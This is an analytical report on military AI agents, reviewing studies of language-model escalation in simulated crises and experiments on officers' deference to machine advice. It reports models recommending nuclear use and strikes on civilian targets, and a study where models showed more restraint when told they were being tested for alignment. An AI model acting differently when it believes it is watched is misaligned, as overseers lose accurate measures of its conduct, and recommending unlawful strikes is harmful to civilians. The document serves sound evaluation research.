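Contracting staff already use agents daily. The Army's 418th Contracting Support Brigade began using three agents on 8 April 2026. One drafts market research reports, a second drafts statements of work for contractors, and a third reviews those statements. Rodriguez (2026), in *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*, reports that they have made the work faster and better, but gives no figures. All three run on GenAI.mil, so the third may well overlook the same things as the second.

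### Claims about time saved

The best-designed logistics test dates from early 2024. Staff officers at several American commands planned supply movements, one team with generative AI and another without, and the assessors did not know which team had produced which plan. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans* quotes the director, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who saw "a lot of value" for certain uses. But the article gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the AI team did better, or by how much.

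Four American commands and agencies are testing a newer system, the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, until at least March 2027. Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command said in Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026), a sponsored article, that the tool can suggest a way round a broken rail line in seconds, while officers with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. Toomey also thinks the tool is more objective, because officers who have worked hard on a course of action want it to be chosen. Human staffs do have this problem, but software with the wrong burn rate would misjudge every course of action that needs the reserve to wait, and there might be no officer with a rival plan to object.

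Counts of agents are hard to interpret too. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously in September 2026. The Department of War has reported that the agency runs nearly 200 robotic process automations, which save an estimated 300,000 hours a year. Programs of this kind normally follow fixed steps, such as copying a number from one form to another. If both counts refer to the same programs, at least some of the "agents" may be ordinary automation with a new name.

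Other figures come only from vendors. C3 AI's *A U.S. Department of Defense Agency Strengthens Logistics Resilience with AI* claims that a fuel supply tool saves more than 20,000 hours a year. With about 200 users, that is roughly two hours a week each, which is plausible. DEFCON AI has announced a five-year, $115 million agreement to build logistics prototypes for the Marine Corps, which is evidence of demand but not yet of results.

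### When mistakes come to light

In logistics, people use judgment mostly before and after the calculation. Officers first decide which stock report and burn rate to trust, and the commander later decides how small a margin to accept. Intelligence work has no such calculation and needs judgment throughout. Someone has to decide whether a villager is honest, whether engineers near a ford mean an attack or a bluff, and what a summary can safely leave out. By the time an officer sees an agent's draft assessment, the agent has already settled many of these questions by sorting and summarising the reports. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* recommends checks between steps because agents' errors can build up over long tasks. A logistics officer can do this by checking each number before the agent uses it, but an intelligence officer would have to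 go back to the original reports.

Logistics mistakes also tend to show sooner. After one day at the river, the brigade knows how much fuel it has burned and can correct the rate for the next day. Overestimates are less obvious because nobody complains about spare fuel, even when it sits in trucks that another unit could have used. A mistake in a contract may take months to notice.

A staff may never discover an intelligence mistake. If the commander moves two companies to the ford because of the villager's story and no attack comes, the staff may conclude that the companies deterred it. Even a clear outcome is weak evidence of how good an agent's judgment is, since "likely" events should fairly often not happen. If an agent's "likely" judgments came true only half the time instead of 70 percent, a staff would need more than 40 of them with known outcomes to have a good chance of detecting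 the shortfall. A brigade is unlikely to collect that many in one battle.

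## Do language models lean towards certain military choices?

An officer who accepts an agent's recommendation also accepts whatever tendency produced it. Suppose an agent recommends counterattacks slightly more often than experienced officers would. Each recommendation would look reasonable on its own, but if fifty brigades used the same model, the tendency would push all fifty plans in the same direction. Human staffs have tendencies too, but these vary from one brigade to the next.

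In simulated crises, some models threaten or use force readily, and none is neutral. How readily a model escalates depends on its maker, the country it acts for and the wording of the prompt, and it can change when someone asks the same question again. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models playing national leaders or their advisers, so it applies much less to an agent that drafts options for a brigade.

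### Early studies and human comparisons

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one language model at a time play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first and that no pattern predicted when. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear choices were rare.

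Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers considerably.

A comparison using newer models is less alarming, though its human players were students. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the students' option 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Random picks would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time, since each choice had three to six options. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and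 cooperation, and reasoned little about an adversary. That would be a weakness in a staff wargame, where much of the work is predicting how the enemy will respond.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield.

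| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate, because both of its all-out wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate.

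The models made no concessions in 329 turns, although the game offered eight, ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender. At the river, the best plan might be to give up the bridge and fight from better ground, but an agent with the same tendency would never propose that to the commander.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, which could explain part of the change. Payne's deadlines also ended the game, so a losing player had nothing left to protect. Military orders are full of deadlines, but a brigade still has to fight after they pass.

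The prompts also encouraged aggression. In some scenarios a player was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and one of the two leaders was described as unpredictable. There were no human players for comparison. The games show that these models will play a reckless leader convincingly, but they are weaker evidence that the models would give a cautious commander reckless advice.

### One decision at a time

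*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models each recommended one of five actions for a named state, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and asked every question five times.

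ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Both are Chinese models. Across all models, nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from the number of turns. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so if each of two players chose to use nuclear weapons on 2 percent of turns, nearly half the games would include nuclear use. The rest probably comes from the prompts and from players reacting to each other. A staff that tests an agent on single questions could therefore miss what happens over a long exercise.

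Models are also hard to classify as simply aggressive or cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58 percent of answers) and nuclear use more often than any other model. It declined to cooperate on arms control 69 percent of the time.

The country being advised mattered more than the wording. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible because states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early use to deter a conventional attack. By contrast, in an earlier test of broader foreign-policy choices, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The two tests used different questions and models,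 so neither gives a reliable correction for a particular country. A staff that has an agent play the enemy could still check for country bias by rerunning the wargame with the enemy's name removed.

Limiting models to fixed options may distort all such results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. An agent that writes a plan in its own words can add such conditions, so multiple-choice tests may make its advice look cruder than it would be in practice.

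### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played all six countries in 30 simulated air conflicts. Their 30 possible actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five kinds of dual-use target, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian targets. It may permit an attack on a dual-use target, but a commander has to weigh the military gain against the likely harm to civilians.

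Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per conflict, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. At least one such strike occurred in two-thirds of Llama's conflicts and about a sixth of Gemini's. Six countries each took three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 actions per conflict, so random choices would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. The models clearly avoided them most of the time. But a staff can't treat even one unlawful recommendation in a hundred as a minor fault, because an officer who approves it is responsible for the attack.

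The choice of model mattered more than the setting. Drinkall set the same conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East and found no significant difference in strikes on civilian targets, though with only ten conflicts per model in each region, the test could have missed a modest difference. Strikes on dual-use targets varied somewhat by region for Gemini and Llama.

Drinkall also gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This could mean that models become less careful over a long conflict, or that they were responding to a worsening war. Drinkall concedes that the menu of actions may have encouraged violence, since half of them were strikes. A real staff would also have a list of places that nobody may attack,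 and ordinary software could reject any plan that targeted one.

### A sentence can change the answer

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war as a country's leader. Each scenario set five forecasts to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. In half of the runs, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

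That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell in every model, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12. On average, the models gave civilian victims about the same relative weight as before, but success and domestic support counted for less.

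The experiment shows that a test can lower the score it is supposed to measure, though it doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone. A headquarters that tries out an agent with prompts that look like a safety exam may see more restraint than the agent will show when given an ordinary order. Chupilkin recommends testing with and without the announcement.

The language a model reasons in can change how often it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one scenario, where the country was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when given an English prompt and told to reason in English. When given the same prompt but told to reason in Japanese, it did so in 37 percent. With the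 English prompt and neither instruction, the rate was 40 percent, so telling the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled it.

Touchent's scenario was deliberately amoral. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language, so the effect of language is far from universal. It could still matter in a multinational headquarters, where two officers might ask the same model the same question in different languages and get different advice.

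### Measuring instability

A model is unstable if it makes different decisions about the same situation when someone rewords the question or asks it again. Counting different answers is easy in a multiple-choice test but harder when the model writes free text, because two differently worded paragraphs may recommend the same thing.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used software that compares the meaning of words in context. They asked five models to advise a president during a crisis over Taiwan, collected 20 answers at a time and compared all 190 possible pairs:

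inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

Identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. To calibrate the scale, the researchers altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

All five models gave answers that differed in meaning. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. Both answers called for talks through the United Nations, but a commander would have to prepare for quite different operations.

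Much of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Shrivastava and colleagues set it to zero for four of the models, which largely removes the randomness, and then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. The answers varied less than before, but they still differed more than paraphrases of the same answer would.

The newer models in the nuclear benchmark also gave inconsistent answers. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. This figure makes the inconsistency look larger than it is, because even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give the same answer in all five runs only 44 percent of the time. It is more worrying that on 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the figure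 was 42 percent. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be so different.

Variation in a model's answers is useful when a staff is developing courses of action, since doctrine requires them to differ, but it is a problem when the staff asks which course to choose. Asking the model the same question five times takes little effort and would at least show the officer whether it answers consistently.

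### Can users reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think researchers have exaggerated the danger, because users can control much of it without technical training. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small Mistral model that had little safety training, running each version ten times.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average escalation score by 38 percent, and lowering it to 0.01 reduced the score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write private thoughts about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28 percent. Asking specifically for thoughts about de-escalation reduced it most, by 57 percent, and eliminated the nuclear attacks. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent. The practical finding for officers is that telling the model to work through the problem helped more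 than giving it extra background.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model, which is weak support for that conclusion, as they partly acknowledge. They also didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their objectives. This matters because a brigade that abandoned the river without a fight would score very well on de-escalation but fail its mission.

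Lowering the temperature is also an unreliable fix, because it makes a model's most likely answer more frequent, whatever that answer is. Suppose the choice depends on one word, and at a temperature of 1 the model picks "attack" 70 percent of the time and "wait" 30 percent. It would pick "attack" 84 percent of the time at 0.5 and almost 99 percent at 0.2. The Mistral model evidently tended towards milder actions, so a lower temperature made it less aggressive. A model that tended to attack would become more aggressive while also seeming more dependable.

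Prompts have a similar weakness, since they can make a model more likely to escalate as well as less. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4, though five of the eight models showed no significant change. The staff college's wargame had already shown how much the detail in a prompt can affect the result. Whoever writes an agent's standing instructions may therefore be deciding how much risk it takes, which is supposed to be the commander's decision.

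### From head of state to staff officer

Rivera, Payne, Drinkall and Chupilkin had the model play a country or its leader. Touchent, Shrivastava and Jensen had it act as an adviser, but still on national decisions. A staff agent at the river receives a mission, a commander's intent and a list of restrictions, and drafts options within them. It doesn't decide whether to go to war or threaten a nuclear strike.

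Those limits rule out many of the worst choices in these studies, but the agent could still tend to attack rather than delay, keep too small a reserve or accept heavy losses to save time. COA-GPT's heavy losses are one possible example. These tendencies may also change whenever a headquarters changes its model, which could happen often under Pentagon policy.

The river case suggests a more relevant test, because the choice between courses A and B depends on how heavily the commander weighs casualties. Researchers could give an agent the full order and each set of weights a hundred times, with varied wording, and count how often its recommendation follows the commander's priorities. Equal weights favour A, so an agent that kept recommending B under them would be adding a preference of its own. Staffs of experienced officers could do a smaller version of the exercise to show whether the agent's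 preference was stronger than theirs.

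## Do officers defer to machine recommendations?

On simple tasks, military personnel don't often follow a machine's wrong advice, and some trust a machine less than a human analyst. In one experiment, West Point cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. Israeli personnel were more willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from people than from a machine, and Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored a machine's labels altogether. The clearest account of a staff deferring to a bad plan is an anecdote from one wargame. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officers defer to a machine-drafted course of action, which is much harder to check than the identity of an aircraft.

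Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and the crews usually relied on the automated settings. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

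### Following wrong advice

Both papers use the same test. Participants see an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decide whether it is friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They do five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier rounds and five harder ones. After most answers, an adviser gives an identification, and the participant can keep the answer or change it. The survey presents the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It randomly selects which adviser appears and whether the advice is right.

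Horowitz and Kahn gave the test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of a change depended on the participant's background in AI, meaning how much they knew about it, had heard about it and had used it. The chance was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

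If the curve holds for officers, a short introductory course could make them rely on an agent more, and they would need further training before they relied on it less. But the top of the curve is based on only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also counts switches whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so it shows how much people relied on the AI but not how often that was a mistake.

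Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers make fewer mistakes than civilians. In May 2025 they gave the test to 236 West Point cadets, 45 percent of those invited. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their main result covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. But in the same paper, Kahn and colleagues also put the chance of this mistake at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

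The two pairs of figures have different denominators. The lower pair includes rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher pair comes from a statistical model of only the wrong-advice rounds, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Leaving the right-advice rounds, about half of the total, out of the lower pair gives almost the same figures as the model, so the adjustment changes little.

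| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The last row estimates how often participants who had the right answer gave it up when the AI contradicted them. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the wrong one had started with the right one. Cadets were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds and civilians in 52 percent. If they were right as often in the scored rounds, which were easier, cadets gave up a right answer about one time in ten and civilians about one time in three. This is the most useful of the three rates for a headquarters, because it applies to an officer who is right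 and has to decide whether to keep that answer.

The practice scores also suggest that the cadets may have switched less often simply because they were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52 percent, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In the larger survey, too, people who did well in practice switched less often. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure skill well. Guessing alone would produce a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the civilians' scores had a standard deviation of 25, so most of the variation among them could be luck.

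The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were in common use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. That is fair for recognising aircraft, but the experiment tests how people react to an adviser that the survey calls an AI, and civilians in 2022 may have pictured something quite different from what cadets pictured in 2025. The cadets also came from one American academy and were 72 percent men, while the civilians came from nine countries and were 43 percent men. Kahn and colleagues think military training is a likely cause of the difference in results but accept that they can't prove it. A cleaner test would compare cadets with students at an ordinary American university in the same month.

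Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The civilians hardly reacted to either description. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but it couldn't have helped them, because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A staff is in a similar position when it has only the supplier's word that an agent has been thoroughly tested.

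### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. The cadet figure is about eleven times the reported rate of automation bias among cadets, but this almost certainly doesn't mean that algorithm aversion was eleven times as common.

About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, and 229 rounds (44.4 percent) were coded as averse. That would mean the cadets rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time. This high rate seems to come from the coding, which counts people as following advice only if they switch answers. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse. Most of the 229 rounds must be like this, since the cadets were usually right at first. The true rate of aversion depends on how often cadets were wrong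 at first, got the right answer from the AI and still kept their own. Until someone counts those rounds, the experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians are.

Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system and used it to test how military personnel decide on strikes. The two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes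 that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but calls this "a single study with clear limitations".

These results count against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever software proposes, but people can prefer human sources and still trust both too much. Suppose participants approve 80 percent of the strikes that officers propose and 70 percent of those that software proposes, and half of the proposals in each group are bad. Even if participants approved all of the software's good proposals, they would also approve 40 percent of its bad ones, despite approving its proposals less often than the officers'. A direct test of automation bias needs proposals that the researchers know are wrong, but there may be no agreed right answer about how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

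An explanation can help people accept the software's advice when it is right, but a persuasive one may also lead them to approve a bad strike when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which oversimplified or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, while the best designs encouraged people to verify the output. In the river example, this would favour a link to the engineer's measurement of the ford over a well-written paragraph on why tanks can't use it.

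The Australian experiment, reported by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, used decisions with known right answers. In it, 81 officer cadets controlled a simulated remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. The person sometimes had a gun and sometimes had only a camera or a phone. The rules allowed the cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the labels could be right or wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a significant effect on how often the cadets decided correctly.

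Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. But their eyes were not very reliable. In the clearer footage of one scene, the published estimates imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29 percent when the person had a camera. A correct label could have helped in the camera clips, so ignoring it may have led to more wrong decisions. With 81 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

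### An assistant that took up attention

A machine adviser can do harm even when people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, because reading the advice takes time. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested a language model assistant that suggested the next step in guarding a secure site. The researchers came from CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. This experiment is the closest to a planning agent, although the decisions were small, such as whether to send a guard or a drone.

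The assistant consisted of three agents. One used US Army manuals to write an overall plan at the start. Another monitored the simulation's event log and turned the plan into a suggested next step, usually within ten seconds. The third answered typed questions. Ten CAE employees without military experience took part. Each played four rounds, with and without the assistant, and with either five consecutive threats or fourteen that could overlap. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at.

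In a typical round, the participants gave the assistant about four yes-or-no replies and asked it roughly one real question. Yet they spent around a fifth of their time looking at it, which left them less time to watch the site. In the busy rounds, they investigated 84 percent of the threats without the assistant and 67 percent with it, a difference of about two threats out of fourteen. The share they fully dealt with barely changed, at 42 percent without it and 41 percent with it. In the quiet rounds, the assistant made no significant difference.

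Price and colleagues describe performance as comparable with and without the assistant. That is true of the threats participants dealt with, but missing two more threats matters to anyone guarding a site. Participants also rated the assistant less trustworthy in the busy rounds, when they most needed help.

The model gave participants some reason to doubt it. It told one participant that more armed units were available when there was only one, and it invented a location for the main entrance. Most of its suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but it had no information on where the units were, so it couldn't identify the one closest to a threat.

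A study of ten civilians can't show how a trained staff would behave, and Price and colleagues think the task may have been too simple to need an assistant. They counted questions and tracked eye movements, which shows how much attention people paid to the assistant but not how often they followed its suggestions. The negative result is still fairly credible because CAE built the assistant and had reason to hope it would help. An operations officer who has to read an agent's running commentary during a battle could have the same problem.

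### A flawed plan at the War College

The best-known account of a staff deferring to a language model comes from the Army War College's wargame of 18 July 2025, in which the first plan produced by the software, Donovan, did not account for the limits on resources. Wilcox and Metcalf report that one member still deferred to the software after the fault was known, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They think the plan anchored the team, delayed its corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

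As a precaution after earlier trials, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start, but the players turned to Donovan as soon as the rules allowed. The advice to think first evidently did not make them cautious about Donovan's output.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". There was no comparison team working from an equally flawed human plan, and people can become attached to a bad first plan whoever wrote it. The remark is also ambiguous, since the speaker may have been defending the plan, which would be automation bias, or explaining how the team had missed the mistake.

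In another exercise at the college, on 1 July, the students by contrast ended with a policy proposal far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Together, the two accounts show that officers can stick to a machine's proposal or move well away from it, but not how often they do either.

### Why the results disagree

Different stakes explain part of the disagreement. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on software when many civilians could die. In the aircraft test, mistakes had no consequences, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for finishing regardless of how they performed.

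Senior officers say that the stakes affect how much they trust military AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology, which varied in nine ways, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it harmed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.47 for the versions that harmed the most civilians, 0.59 for moderately precise versions and 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous versions and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Whether an adversary also had the technology made no clear difference to officers' trust.

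The survey measures what officers say about trust, but an officer who claims to distrust AI may still sign its plan when tired. Lushenko presents it as a study of strategic decisions, but it described technology used on the ground, in the air or in space for purposes that included strikes. These descriptions resemble weapons and drones more than a planning agent. One respondent wanted precision above 95 percent in any strike system without a human to hold accountable, but nobody can give an officer a comparable figure for a plan to defend a river.

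Training and warnings may explain some of the other differences. Deference was low among both the West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, and the Australian cadets, who had just heard that the labels could be wrong. But the War College's precautions did not prevent its team's trouble. A warning may work better when people can act on it at once by looking at the picture than when they still have to find the fault, as a team using planning software does.

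A heavier workload seems to make people rely on machine advice more in some settings and less in others. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that pressure increases reliance. In CAE's busy rounds, people asked no more questions and trusted the assistant less. The difference may be the effort needed to accept the advice. Survey participants could change an answer about an aircraft with one click, while users of CAE's assistant had to read full sentences as threats appeared elsewhere on the screen. In a headquarters, a busy staff will probably ignore an agent that keeps sending messages, but may well accept an agent's draft if it becomes the plan unless somebody objects.

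A machine's past reliability also affects how much people defer to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft test, the advice was wrong about half the time and the scored rounds gave no feedback, so participants could not see the adviser repeatedly proved right. Officers would find it harder to stay alert with an agent that had produced correct fuel estimates for three months, and none of these experiments tested a situation like that.

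### From an aircraft to a course of action

People in the aircraft test could check the AI's answer against the picture in front of them. An officer reviewing a course of action can check parts of it, such as a load limit, but not whether holding the bank is wiser than counterattacking. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of bias because participants couldn't see one of the three features and so couldn't verify the advice. That was the right choice for counting mistakes, but those rounds most resemble planning.

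The aircraft test also differs from staff planning in the order of events. People in the test give their own answer before they receive advice, and a reminder of that answer appears on the screen. A staff that asks an agent for a first draft has not yet formed an answer. The cadets' success in keeping right answers is therefore little evidence of how officers in that position would respond to an agent's draft.

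Officers can also accept part of a plan and change the rest. Suppose an agent drafts course A for the river in 40 lines, and the operations officer rewrites six of them. If line three states that tanks can't use the ford, and nobody has questioned it, the staff has deferred on the point that matters most, even though the edits suggest independent judgment. Counting edits would not reveal this, since the officer may have left most of the 34 unchanged lines alone because they are right.

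Kahn and colleagues point out that the aircraft test did not cover omissions either. These may be the more serious danger in planning, because an officer can ask why a plan calls a ford impassable but has nothing to prompt a question if the plan never mentions the ford.

Working in a team could make officers defer less or more. If each of five officers has a 30 percent chance of spotting a fault, and they read the plan independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will see it. But staff officers talk to each other and may assume that someone else has checked. If that lowers each officer's chance to 10 percent, the team's chance falls to 41 percent, and probably lower, because the officers are likely to miss the same things.

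Officers may also defer to a machine because they have been ordered to. Kahn and colleagues note that a procedure might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If a division's standing instructions require its brigades to use the agent's fuel figures, a logistics officer who uses them is following orders rather than showing bias. Tests of individual psychology wouldn't detect this problem, and training the officer wouldn't fix it.

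Some of these differences could make officers more sceptical of a plan than of an identification. They have years of planning experience, they must defend the plan to a commander, and soldiers may die if it is wrong. On balance, officers probably defer more when they can't check the advice and have no plan of their own, so deference in staff work is likely to be more common than the low rate among cadets suggests. This is a guess from narrow tasks, and an experiment with real staffs could easily overturn it.

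### The missing experiment

In the experiment, the organisers would plant faults in a finished plan, give it to staff teams, and count how many faults the teams found before briefing it. Each team would have the division's order, the annexes, the commander's guidance and a few hours.

| Planted fault | How a team could catch it |
|---|---|
| The bridge's load limit differs from the one in the engineer's report | Open the report |
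| The reserve's fuel estimate uses the burn rate of a lighter vehicle | Find the right table and redo the sum |
| The plan never mentions the ford | Notice that it is missing |
| The plan holds the bank, although the commander gave casualties triple weight | Compare the plan with the commander's guidance |

In the most important comparison, organisers would give teams the same plan but tell some that an agent had drafted it and others that another staff had, and explain the deception afterwards. If teams found fewer faults when they believed an agent had drafted the plan, they would be deferring to the machine. If both groups found equally few, the problem would be poor checking in general, and warnings about AI would do little to fix it. Other teams would spend the first half hour sketching their own course of action before seeing the draft, to test whether doing so protects officers as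 it may have protected the cadets.

The organisers would also have to count the correct items that a team makes wrong. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 items, and 50 are wrong. The officers correct 40 of the 50 but also spoil 5 percent of the 950 that were right, or about 48. The plan now has about 58 errors, more than the agent made. The better an agent is, the more harm this kind of aversion can do, so some of the plans should contain no planted faults.

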